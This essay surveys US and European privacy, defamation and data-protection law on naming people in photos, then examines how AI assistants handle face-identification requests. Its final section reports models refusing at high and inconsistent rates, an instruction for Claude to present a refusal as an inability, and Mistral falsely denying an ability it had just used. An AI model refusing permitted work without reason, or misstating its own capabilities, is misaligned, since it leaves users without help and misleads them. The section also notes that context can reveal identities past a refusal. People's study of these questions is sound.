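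In *Sidis v. F-R Publishing* (1940), a federal appeals court considered a New Yorker profile of William James Sidis, who had lectured Harvard mathematicians at 11. He had since taken clerical jobs and tried to be forgotten. The magazine described his rented room and his collection of streetcar transfers. The judges called the article merciless but ruled against him, because the public could still want to know what had become of a famous prodigy. They said a claim might still succeed if revelations were "so intimate and so unwarranted" that they would outrage the community's sense of decency.

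That test suits a person who was once famous better than one who never was. In *Shulman v. Group W Productions* (1998), the California Supreme Court considered the case of a woman whom rescuers had cut from a wrecked car. A television crew filmed the rescue and recorded her words through a microphone worn by a flight nurse. The court asked whether the facts broadcast had a logical connection to the event that made her newsworthy, and whether the intrusion was greatly out of proportion to their relevance. It found that her injuries and distress met this standard because the programme was about rescue work.

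She could still sue over how the crew had obtained some of the material, including the recording inside the helicopter. US law treats intrusion as a separate wrong, and newsworthiness does not excuse it. An intrusion claim over a face search alone would be difficult because the search, unlike a hidden microphone, compares pictures that are already online. The US generally lacks rules on face searches, but Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law requires private companies to obtain consent before collecting a scan of someone's face.

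Under *Shulman*, publishing a person's name is easier to defend than publishing most other details about them. What someone did in a public street is seldom a private fact, and their identity is closely connected to it in a way that their medical history or sexual orientation usually is not. American law therefore leaves the decision to name a bystander almost entirely to editors, as long as the name is correct.

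### Nicholas Sandmann's lawsuits

In January 2019 a video showed Nicholas Sandmann, a 16-year-old from a Catholic school in Kentucky, face to face with Nathan Phillips, a Native American man who was drumming and singing near the Lincoln Memorial. Sandmann was smiling and wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat. Phillips told The Washington Post that the boy had "blocked my way and wouldn't allow me to retreat". Many outlets repeated the remark, and the teenager became a symbol in an argument about Trump's supporters.

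Longer videos showed that Phillips had walked up to the students and that another group had been insulting them beforehand. The New York Times headline had said that the boys "mob" a Native elder. The paper changed "mob" to "surrounding" and added a note about the fuller footage. Its article did not name Sandmann but embedded a video that showed his face.

Sandmann sued eight news organisations for defamation. The Washington Post, CNN and NBC settled before a court had decided whether they were liable. The New York Times, CBS, ABC, Rolling Stone and the newspaper group Gannett fought the claims and won. Law&Crime reported that the trial judge said they had been "covering a matter of great public interest". Under *Gertz*, that could not decide the case. He ruled for them because he considered Phillips's remarks opinion, which cannot be defamatory unless it implies false facts.

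In August 2023 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that whether Sandmann "blocked" Phillips depended on Sandmann's intent, which no video could prove. It also noted that the stories gave competing accounts and that the online articles embedded, linked to or referred to footage, so readers could see that the claim was Phillips's view. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

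Legal Insurrection's *Nick Sandmann Loses Appeal Over Dismissal of Defamation Claims* quotes the dissenting judge, who wrote that the videos showed Sandmann only standing still and smiling. He wanted a jury to decide whether the outlets had taken reasonable care. In *6th Circuit's Sandmann ruling blurs the distinction between fact and opinion*, Baughman also objected to the ruling and predicted that publishers would abuse it.

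The critics are most convincing about Phillips's remark to CBS that Sandmann had slid left and right to stay in front of him, because video can show whether someone stepped sideways. The majority treated the description of these movements as part of Phillips's explanation of what he thought the boy intended, which is a generous reading. The majority was more convincing about "blocked", since two people can watch a boy stand still and honestly disagree about whether he is in the way.

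Sandmann's youth and obscurity hardly affected the result. The lower standard of fault for private people helps only if the publisher made a false statement of fact, and the appeals court found none. A private-facts claim would have been unlikely to succeed either, because the encounter took place in front of a crowd at a national monument. A newspaper can still be liable under Kentucky law for quoting somebody else's defamatory statement, even a newsworthy one. If Phillips had falsely said that Sandmann hit him, the outlets would have needed a defence other than that they were quoting him.

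### The European Court's criteria

The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life in Article 8 and freedom of expression in Article 10, and neither automatically outweighs the other. In two German cases decided on 7 February 2012, the European Court of Human Rights set out how to balance them.

*Axel Springer v. Germany* concerned a report in the newspaper Bild that police had caught a television actor with cocaine at a Munich beer festival. German courts penalised the publisher, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated the publisher's freedom of expression. *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* concerned photos of Princess Caroline of Monaco and her husband on a skiing holiday. The court found that Germany had not violated the couple's rights by allowing a magazine to print one of the photos.

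Together, the judgments give these criteria:

1. **Contribution to a debate of general interest.** Crime and politics usually qualify, while rumours about a president's marriage did not. The skiing photo was acceptable because the article discussed how the family was behaving during the illness of Caroline's father, the reigning prince.
2. **How well known the person is, and the subject of the report.** A private person unknown to the public can claim particular protection. The actor was a public figure, and his role as a police superintendent in a popular series made his arrest more newsworthy.
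3. **The person's earlier conduct.** The actor had discussed his private life in interviews, so he could expect less privacy. Having cooperated with the press before does not remove all protection.
4. **How the publisher obtained the information, and whether it is true.** Bild's information was accurate, and a prosecutor had confirmed it.
5. **Content, form and consequences.** Courts consider how the report portrays the person, how widely it circulated and what happened to them afterwards.
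6. **Severity of the penalty.** Even a mild one can discourage reporting.
7. **Circumstances in which someone took the photo.** This comes from *Von Hannover*, where the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the subject had consented and whether the photographer had used subterfuge. It added that a photo may intrude on an unknown private person more than a written article does.

The court gives these criteria no fixed weights. National courts do the balancing, and if they have done it properly, the court requires strong reasons to overrule them. Balancing case by case lets courts consider the particular person and picture, but makes the result harder to predict than in the US. The US Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Gertz* because it would leave publishers unsure what to expect.

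In *Bild GmbH & Co. KG v. Germany* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights applied most of the criteria to a police officer. Bild's website had published security footage of an arrest at a Bremen nightclub, in which one officer hit and kicked a man on the ground. A different officer, who had only helped bring the man down, was recognisable for several seconds. He complained that strangers and his children had confronted him about the footage. German courts ordered Bild to blur his face in any future use of it.

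The European Court of Human Rights accepted the German courts' reasoning about the first video, which left out the man's aggressive behaviour and had a commentary that made the officers look like thugs. It did not accept that reasoning for the second video, which showed the behaviour, or as grounds for restricting all future publications. Requiring the press to blur officers' faces in every story could stop it from showing them at work without their consent. But the court did not regard the officer as a public figure, and said that an officer's right to a private life may outweigh the freedom to publish if showing his face is likely to cause specific harm to him or his family.

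### Data protection and the reporter's search

Defamation and privacy law mostly apply when somebody publishes, but European data protection law also covers the search for a person's identity. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photo of a recognisable person is personal data. When software processes the face to identify someone, the result is biometric data, and Article 9 prohibits processing it unless an exception applies.

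Regulators have used these rules against companies that build face collections. Italy and France each fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it about €30 million in 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Regulators have had more trouble enforcing the rules against PimEyes. The data protection authority LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021) reasoned that the GDPR applied to PimEyes, even though the company gave an address in the Seychelles, because it was likely to process European users' data. MLex's *Noyb sues Hamburg data watchdog over lack of action against PimEyes* (2026) reports that, according to the privacy group Noyb, Hamburg's regulator considers the service illegal but will not go further because PimEyes's headquarters seem to be in Dubai.

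Lawyers disagree about whether people who use such a service break the law. Gerrit-Jan Zwenne, a law professor at Leiden, thinks a private individual's search is unlikely to be an immediate violation, according to Leiden University's *Tinder match?* (2024). Bovermann and colleagues consider even a private search unlawful. The GDPR allows the use of sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public", but in their view somebody who posts a holiday photo has not published their face for biometric analysis. That argument is persuasive about the search engine's index, but it is less clear how much responsibility falls on a person who uploads one picture.

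A reporter cannot rely on the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities, because reporting is professional work. Article 85 requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and lets them exempt journalism from many of the rules, including Article 9. Hartl, Kandov and Tauber (2025), in *Das (neue) österreichische Medienprivileg*, note that Germany and Austria have used this power differently. Austria had to rewrite its exemption after its Constitutional Court struck down a version that favoured media companies too broadly. A search that is lawful in one country may therefore be legally doubtful in another.

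The exemption can also cover people who do not work in newsrooms. In the *Buivids* case (2019), the EU's Court of Justice said that a man who had posted a video of Latvian police officers on YouTube might qualify, if his only purpose was to inform the public. Volunteers who identify soldiers or rioters could make the same argument. The argument would be weaker for someone who searches for a stranger out of curiosity and publishes nothing.

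PimEyes has a personal-use rule, but it also shares news stories about how its engine helped reporters, according to the Dublin Inquirer's *As government moves to give Gardaí facial-recognition tech, it’s already available*. This publicity cannot give a newsroom a legal basis for its search. Before uploading a face, an editor in Europe should record why the story needs the name and which national exemption applies.

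### How far the AI Act's scraping ban reaches

Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act prohibits the sale or use of AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a tool that harvests faces from social networks to create a database of several billion images. Lewandowski (2025) stresses in *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich* that the ban has no exceptions. That is a problem for German plans to let police search the web for faces, and it means journalism is not exempt either.

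The ban is aimed at building the database by scraping, so a newsroom that uploads one face to an existing service probably does not break it. The Future of Privacy Forum reaches a similar conclusion about police, writing that the provision "does not seem to prohibit" the use of existing databases, and calls this a possible legal gap.

However, a service like PimEyes keeps crawling the web, so its database also includes faces collected since the ban. A strict court might say that a customer who searches it is "using" a system that expands a face database. That reading fits some of the Act's wording, but it would extend a ban on collecting faces to searching for them. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that a year after the ban took effect in February 2025, no regulator had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions, so none had tested this reading.

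A newsroom would be at greater legal risk if it built its own search tool. The European Commission's guidelines distinguish untargeted scraping from collecting pictures of particular people or a group defined in advance. Gathering videos from the accounts of 40 known militia commanders looks targeted, while downloading every face from a city's social media pages to find one gunman looks untargeted. A temporary database also counts, so deleting it after the investigation would not solve the problem.

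### The Berkeley Protocol and press codes

The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations offers more practical guidance on searching than most press codes. The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office released it in 2020 and published the final version in 2022. They wrote it mainly for people investigating war crimes and human rights abuses, but reporters can use it too.

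Under the protocol, investigators should test several hypotheses, collect no more personal data than they need, and preserve material so that others can check it. They should also assess the risks to everyone the investigation may affect, including people who just appear in the material. For a face search, that means cropping out bystanders and recording which other candidates they rejected and why. Collecting little data can conflict with preserving enough for a court, but a newsroom can reduce that conflict by storing the full file securely and publishing only what readers need.

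Press codes deal mainly with publication. Under the 2014 version of the Society of Professional Journalists' code, private people have a greater right than public figures to control information about themselves, and American reporters should weigh the consequences of publishing personal information. The society cannot enforce the code and says it is not a set of rules.

The British Editors' Code, which the press regulator IPSO enforces against its member publications, is stricter. Editors must justify intruding into anyone's private life without consent, and should generally not identify a relative or friend of someone accused of a crime unless that relative or friend is genuinely relevant to the story. The public interest can override both rules. The second rule would have been a good reason to leave the former wife of one of the officers who shot Alex Pretti out of the coverage.

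Germany's Press Code has the most specific test for when to identify a suspect publicly. A newspaper should print the suspect's name or a recognisable photo only if the public interest outweighs the suspect's interests, considering the strength of the suspicion, the seriousness of the accusation, the stage of the case and how well known the suspect is. A face match with no corroboration would fail this test because the suspicion would be too weak, however serious the crime.

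These are all general principles that an editor has to apply to face recognition. Bellingcat's rule that a face search never establishes identity by itself is more useful to a reporter, but it covers only accuracy. A newsroom also needs to decide who may authorise a search, which services are safe, and what to do with images of people who turn out to be irrelevant.

Codes can also matter in court. In the Bremen case, the European Court of Human Rights said journalists must base their choices on their profession's ethical rules. A European newsroom that ignores its own code therefore weakens its defence. In the US, a breach might help a private person show negligence, but it would not by itself prove actual malice.

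### An officer, a man hitting him and a woman watching

Suppose a newspaper has a genuine photo of a man hitting a uniformed officer at a demonstration while a woman watches from the pavement. The newspaper has identified all three correctly, with evidence beyond their faces, and wants to print the photo with their names.

| Person | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | Lawful | Depends on what he did and the likely harm to him |
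| Man hitting him | Lawful | Depends on the seriousness of the attack, the evidence and the stage of the case |
| Woman watching | Almost always lawful | Picture may be lawful; name is hard to justify |

In the US, none of the three has a good private-facts claim, because everything happened in public and bears on a newsworthy event. If states or Congress pass laws against naming officers, that could change for the first of the three.

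A European court would look more closely at why readers need each name. The officer is the victim of the blow, so his name adds little, and printing it may expose his family to harassment. If the next photo shows the officer beating the man after the man has surrendered, the argument for identifying the officer is much stronger.

The man has attacked a public servant in front of witnesses. In *Axel Springer*, the court said people cannot use Article 8 to complain of reputational damage that was a foreseeable result of their own actions, such as committing a crime. But a photo of one blow does not show what happened before it, and he is presumed innocent until a court convicts him. A German newspaper might blur his face if the attack was a single shove but name him if it was a stabbing, particularly once his trial has begun.

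DFN's *Infobrief Recht* (2025) explains that German law normally requires a person's consent before anyone publishes their picture, though there are exceptions for current events and public gatherings. If a woman is just standing in the street during a demonstration, these exceptions may cover a wide shot in which she is one of many people. They are much less likely to cover a close crop of her expression, and her name would add nothing to a debate about violence at demonstrations.

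The two systems differ less when the newspaper gets a name wrong. In Europe, a misidentified person who was at home that day has a strong complaint, because the falsehood counts heavily against the publisher. In the US, they could sue as a private person and would usually need to prove only negligence, even if the paper had mistaken them for the officer. An officer on duty nearby whom the paper confused with his colleague would probably have to prove actual malice. If the paper names the right woman but its caption falsely says she encouraged the attack, she can also sue for defamation.

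The search raises a separate problem in Europe. A reporter can argue that journalism required searching for the man's face, and perhaps for the officer's if he used force. The best argument for searching for the woman's face is that she is a witness who could explain what happened before the blow. That could justify looking for her and asking to speak to her, but the newspaper could then report what she saw without naming her, and blur her face.

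## What AI assistants do when a reporter asks who is in a photo

An AI assistant may refuse to identify someone in a photo even when a reporter has good legal and editorial grounds for asking. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can describe a picture and read the text in it, but several of them decline to name a person from their face. Assistants have learned to connect some faces with names from captioned pictures in their training data, so they mostly recognise famous people. A face search engine instead looks the face up in an index. When an assistant does give a name, it usually offers no list of candidates, similarity score or matching photo, so the reporter has little to check.

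### OpenAI's first tests

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) is a safety report on the version of GPT-4 that let users ask about images. OpenAI tested whether the model would identify celebrities, public servants and politicians, "semi-private" people and private people. It used public photo collections for the public figures, including one of members of Congress, and photos of employees for the semi-private and private people.

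OpenAI reported that it could steer the model to refuse more than 98% of these requests and bring its accuracy down to 0%. That score shows that the model had stopped answering, not that it was unable to recognise anyone, because the tests gave it five possible answers and random guessing would score about 20%.

The model also refused to say whether two photos showed the same person. That cost fact-checkers a simple way to test a caption.

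Blind people lost more. OpenAI had tested the model with Be My Eyes, whose app describes the world to people with little or no sight, and 16,000 of them were trying it by September 2023. Many wanted to know what the people around them looked like, as sighted people can. OpenAI decided to let the app describe faces without naming anyone, and hoped to find a way "someday" to let blind users identify people too.

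The company left open whether a model should identify "public figures such as Alan Turing". Turing, the British mathematician, died in 1954 and his portrait is in many books, so naming him harms nobody. His example is a good argument against refusing every request, but it doesn't help with the difficult cases, which involve living people known for one event.

### Claude's "face blind" instruction

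In 2024 Anthropic published the system prompts for its Claude apps, the instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, quotes one telling Claude to respond "as if it is completely face blind". Claude was told never to name a person in an image or imply that it recognised them. If the user supplied a name, Claude could discuss the person with that name but was not allowed to confirm that the picture showed them.

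A reporter who uploaded a photo of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest and said who she was could therefore ask about her career or the charges. Claude did not say whether the photo looked like her, but this mattered little to the reporter because an assistant's agreement would have been weak evidence anyway. But the rule also meant that if a user uploaded the misattributed student photo and called the woman Renee Good, Claude could have given an accurate account of Good's life without pointing out that the photo showed someone else. An assistant that discusses a supplied name should add that it has not checked whether the name fits the picture.

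The words "as if" caused a different problem, because they meant Claude had to present a refusal as an inability. A reporter who reads "I can't recognise this person" might conclude that the man is obscure, when he could be a head of state.

The instruction covered Anthropic's apps but not its API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude, and Willison wondered whether the model would say more about faces there. By September 2026 the instruction was gone. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains no instruction about recognising faces, though it does tell Claude not to use a name that "the person" has not given. That rule seems to be about what to call the user, but the reason for it applies equally to photos, since a name is "a claim about who someone is" and Claude cannot verify it.

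### The companies' rules in late 2026

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a product, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. A refusal happens earlier, when the model declines to answer. Policies and refusals often don't match. A policy may allow a question that the model won't answer, or forbid a use that the model can't detect.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from building "facial recognition databases without data subject consent" or identifying people in public spaces remotely and in real time. Both bans already appeared in an older copy of the policies kept by the software company Databricks. The policies also prohibit harassment, defamation, and profiling people or distributing their private information without authorisation, but they do not forbid asking who is in a photo.

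The ban on face databases could still apply to an investigative team. Unlike the EU's AI Act, OpenAI's rule doesn't distinguish between scraping everyone's faces and collecting pictures of a few known militia commanders, who are unlikely to consent. OpenAI may grant "specific partners" an exception after considering who they are, what they plan to do and what safeguards they have. Its only example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement. A newsroom could ask, but nothing in the policy suggests OpenAI had newsrooms in mind.

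Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents. The policy forbids using facial recognition to target or track people without their consent. It also bans unmasking anonymous people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". The same section exempts journalism, provided that nobody uses it for the prohibited purposes.

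That exemption works well for unmasking, because the ban on it depends on the user's intent, so a reporter could try to find out who runs an anonymous propaganda account. The exemption's effect on facial recognition is less clear, because the policy prohibits that without mentioning intent. The question seldom arises in practice, because Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, states that Claude refuses to name anyone in a picture. Anthropic offers verified users adjusted safeguards for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but names no such programme for the press.

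Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans tracking people without their consent, and using biometrics without "legally-required consent". The second rule depends on local law, so a request that breaks it in Illinois or Germany may be acceptable in a state with no biometric privacy law. Google may also make exceptions for "documentary" purposes or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. This is the most promising wording for journalists in any of these policies, but it includes no procedure for claiming an exception.

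xAI, the company behind Grok, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits stalking, doxing and violating a person's privacy, but has no clause about face recognition or naming people in photos. It does prohibit fabricating or misrepresenting identities and evidence. Users who presented Grok's invented face as that of the officer in Minneapolis would arguably break that rule today, at least if they knew that software had drawn half of it.

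Meta's position is less clear. Somantix Ledger's *Smaller Changes* reports that Meta added a ban on untargeted scraping for face databases to its global AI rules, and its *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* reports that Meta removed one. Either way, the clause covered building databases, not asking about a single photo. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits users from violating the law or others' rights, but anyone can download Llama 4 and run it on their own computer, so Meta is unlikely to notice violations.

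Amazon has the plainest rule. Its *Image understanding limitations* states that Nova models do not support naming individuals in images, documents or videos and will refuse to try. Yet Amazon also sells Rekognition, the program that the BBC used on the Supernova gunman. The company evidently accepts face matching as a separate product that returns a score, but not as a feature of a general assistant.

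### Four pictures and six models

In July 2025 Max Woolf sent four pictures to six models through their APIs and asked each model to name every notable person from left to right. He published the results on his blog, minimaxir.

| Picture | Declined to name anyone | Correct | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama during his 2008 campaign | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen 2.5-VL | None |
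| Woolf himself | GPT-4.1, Claude, Mistral | None | Gemini, Llama and Qwen found nobody notable |
| Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg in Prague | GPT-4.1, Claude | Gemini, Qwen | Llama reversed the two; Mistral named Sheryl Sandberg and Zuckerberg |
| Poster for *The Fantastic Four: First Steps* | GPT-4.1, Claude | Gemini | Llama and Mistral listed the wrong people; Qwen listed the characters |

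Claude's refusals also bear on Willison's question, because Claude declined through the API, where the "face blind" instruction had never applied. The refusals therefore did not depend on that instruction alone. Woolf thought training probably explained the difference between companies.

In the third picture, Mistral named Chan, Zuckerberg's wife, as Sandberg and expressed no doubt. Sandberg, a former Meta executive, appears in many photos with Zuckerberg but, Woolf notes, looks nothing like Chan. The model probably recognised Zuckerberg and then guessed who would be beside him. In a war photo, the same kind of guess could lead a model to name a commander's driver as the commander's usual deputy. Llama's error could be just as serious. It named both people but swapped their positions, which in a photo of a rioter and a bystander would mean accusing the bystander.

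Context may also have helped Gemini with the film poster. The studio released the poster after Gemini's training data ended, but had announced the cast before then. If Gemini had identified the film and could match only Vanessa Kirby, the one woman, to her name, it would have had a one in six chance of putting the three men in the right order by guessing. Its success therefore suggests that it recognised faces but doesn't prove it.

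Mistral told Woolf that it couldn't identify people in images just after it had identified Obama. So even a model's flat statement that it can't do something is weak evidence of what it can do.

After trying more pictures, Woolf estimated Gemini's accuracy on public figures at roughly 90% or higher. That is good enough for a rough index of a photo archive, but at 90%, a picture desk that labelled 10,000 photos would have 1,000 errors to find. We can also learn little from the test about private people, since Woolf was the only one in it and his face had been on his social media profiles since 2018.

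All six models are now old. *Contextual Identity Laundering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, at first refused a user's request to name a man giving a speech in a YouTube video. The post's broader point is that context can reveal a name even when an assistant refuses to recognise a face.

### Connecting a name to a person

In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks closer to an investigator's work. They invented 40 people and gave each one ten images and a written profile, so no real person's privacy was at stake and no model could have learned the identities in advance. Some tasks asked a model to pick out or read private details, and others asked it to connect them, for example by judging whether two images showed the same person or going from a face to a place and then to an identity.

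On the connecting tasks GPT-5 refused 45.6% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download, refused 0.51%. Sun and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, so a model's score is roughly

(1 − refusal rate) × accuracy when it answers.

GPT-5 answered 54% of the time and was right in 91% of those answers, which implies a score of about 0.49, close to its measured score of 0.46. The two differ partly because the published score is an average over several tasks. GPT-5's low score is therefore due far more to refusals than to lack of skill.

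The refusals were also inconsistent. GPT-5 declined 43% of the English tasks and 56% of the Chinese ones. It refused about 30% at its lowest reasoning effort setting and about 68% at its highest. A reporter shouldn't take a refusal as a considered judgement about the person in the photo, because the same question in another language might get an answer.

On average, the models rarely refused, even where the risk to privacy was greatest. They declined 7.9% of the tasks that involved matching known private details to the right person and 4.0% of those that linked a text to a picture. Claude Sonnet 4, which declined to name Obama when Woolf first asked, scored 0.81 on the connecting tasks, so it can't have refused many of them.

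These results are compatible, because Woolf asked for a name that could only come from the face, while the benchmark's documents and images contained identifying details. A rule against recognising faces does little to restrict identification from context. That suits reporters, who should be working from context anyway, but the rule gives limited protection to someone whose name, street and employer are scattered across a few posts.

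### What an assistant can do without naming a face

Much of the work in the earlier cases did not require anyone to recognise a face. An assistant can help a reporter to:

1. **Read what is written in the picture.** This includes captions, name tags, badges, shop signs and unit patches like Larry Brock's. Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes with low-quality, rotated or very small images, so the reporter should zoom in and read the text too.
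2. **Date and locate it.** Weather, posters, road signs and number plates all narrow down when and where someone took a photo. In 2023 GPT-4V could seldom place a picture more precisely than the city. OpenAI pointed out that even this could expose people who don't want to be found, so a reporter shouldn't ask where a woman in hiding is standing.
3. **Find its source.** An assistant with web search can suggest search terms, translate captions and look for the earliest copy. It can also search for documents, such as the court case that identified the officer who shot Renee Good.
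4. **Compare versions.** Claude can examine several images together and describe how they differ. With the two pictures of Levy Armstrong's arrest, that could mean noticing that her expression had changed while the badge and lights had not. But Anthropic's guide also warns that Claude can't tell whether an image is AI-generated and doesn't receive its metadata. Fact-checkers still have to do the overlay and read the file's data themselves.
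5. **List what would confirm or rule out a name.** An assistant that knew only about a "CFD" hat could have listed fire departments in cities beginning with C, and suggested asking the Chicago firefighter where he was that day.

The fifth may be the most useful to a newsroom in a hurry, because it shifts the reporter's attention from how good the match looks to what evidence is missing. Uploading a photo to an assistant still shares it with a company, so a leaked picture needs the same care as with a face search engine.

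### Four policies for naming people

Companies could handle requests to name someone in a photo in at least four ways: refuse all of them, name only famous people, decide by context, or give vetted newsrooms wider access. The table applies each policy to four people like those in the earlier cases. Under every policy, the assistant could still help with clues other than the face.

| Policy | Rioter in the Senate | Soldier in a war video | Masked officer | Stranger under a dead woman's name |
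|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse always | No name | No name | No name | No name |
| Name only famous people | No name, unless he is a known politician | Names a well-known commander but not a conscript | No name | No name, unless she resembles somebody famous |
| Decide by context | Might name him if the picture shows a crime | Might name a suspected killer but not a prisoner | Should refuse to draw or guess the face | A false caption may mislead the assistant |
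| Wider access for vetted newsrooms | Could search, then look for corroboration | Could search for a suspect | Gains little from a covered face | Could find her and ask whether she wants a denial |

**Always refusing** is easy to state as a policy and treats every stranger alike. However, it withholds names that everyone else can see or already knows, which hurts blind users most. They depend on a good caption to learn that a news photo shows the president, whom sighted readers recognise at once. Defenders can reply that photos of famous people usually have captions, and that a reverse image search will find one.

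That is a fair answer for reporters but only a partial one for blind people, who also want to know which relatives are in a family photo. A phone could tell them by comparing faces with an album the family has labelled and agreed to share, without letting anyone use it to identify strangers.

Refusals still make it harder to identify strangers, despite the complaint that they achieve nothing while PimEyes is available. PimEyes is a separate service that charges for full results, and someone has to decide to use it. An assistant that named strangers would put the same ability in an app that people already have open, perhaps while they are looking at someone on a train.

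**Name only famous people.** To follow this rule, a model must first decide whether a face belongs to somebody famous, and its mistakes fall on private people who look like them. Suppose the model knows 100,000 famous faces and wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. The chance that it gives an unknown person a famous name is then

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095,

or nearly one in ten. With one false match per billion comparisons, a rate that the best face recognition software can reach on good photos, it falls to about one in 10,000. But general assistants are not built like that software and don't usually report a score or a threshold. If the picture shows a crime, a wrong match also accuses the celebrity.

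Woolf asks what makes someone notable enough for a model to name. Internet fame is a bad test, because a teenager in one viral video has plenty of captioned pictures but may still legally be a private person. A company could answer both objections by keeping a list of office-holders, performers and historical figures, leaving out anyone known for a single event, and setting a strict threshold. With those limits, the policy would help photo archives and students who find a portrait of Turing. It would do very little for the four people in the table, because most people reporters struggle to name aren't famous.

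An assistant could decide by context, as a sensible person would, and treat a photo of a man attacking a police officer differently from one of a woman at a bus stop. But it can't check what users say about themselves. A stalker can claim to be a reporter, and a real reporter may have a confidential reason for asking that she won't share. The photo doesn't show why the user is asking either, because a journalist and someone planning revenge could upload the same one.

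An assistant can at least avoid inventing motives for the reporter's request. In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave a small model notes about what users probably intended. The requests carried various hidden risks but were not about naming people. When the notes included motives that neither the picture nor the request supported, the share of answers that opened with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45.0%, and the share that were both safe and helpful fell from 25.0% to 11.7%. Notes that kept to the visible evidence, with uncertainty stated, raised the safe and helpful share to 41.7% and hardly changed the share of refusals.

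That suggests that models can use context well when they have it. But a user can still lie, or be sincere and wrong. The people who accused the Chicago firefighter of throwing a fire extinguisher at police were right that a man had thrown one, but they named the wrong man. Context is therefore a good basis for deciding what other help to give, such as searching court records for a reporter but refusing to look up a stranger's address, but a poor one for naming somebody from a face, because the seriousness of an act doesn't affect whether the match is right.

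**Giving vetted newsrooms wider access** would help most with the rioter and the soldier, where the public interest can be strong and a face may be the only lead. But somebody has to decide who counts as a journalist. Requiring a press card would have excluded the Sedition Hunters, who helped the FBI find rioters, and admitted Blaze Media, which accused the wrong woman of planting pipe bombs. ICE List's volunteers say they publish in the public interest, and a state outlet such as Sputnik would say the same. A government could also press a company to drop newsrooms it dislikes.

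The best reply is to vet the proposed use and the safeguards instead of the job title. OpenAI already considers both when it grants exceptions to its partners, and a freelancer or a volunteer group could meet such conditions too. An applicant could agree that an editor or outside reviewer will approve each search, that nobody will publish a name without corroboration, and that anyone it wrongly names can complain to an independent body. That body should decide who gets access, rather than the AI company, which has its own reasons to please governments and avoid bad publicity. Blaze Media might have made these promises and broken them, but it could then have lost its access.

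Oversight would require a record of searches, which is awkward for confidential investigations. The newsroom could keep the log itself and show it to the independent body only after a complaint. The company would still receive each photo unless the software ran on the newsroom's own computers.

Even a vetted newsroom needs a chatbot to return the matching photos, the pages they came from and the other candidates, rather than a single name, so that a reporter can notice when the top result is only a lookalike. Dedicated face search engines already provide some of this evidence, so wider access to an assistant would be worthwhile only if it provided at least as much.
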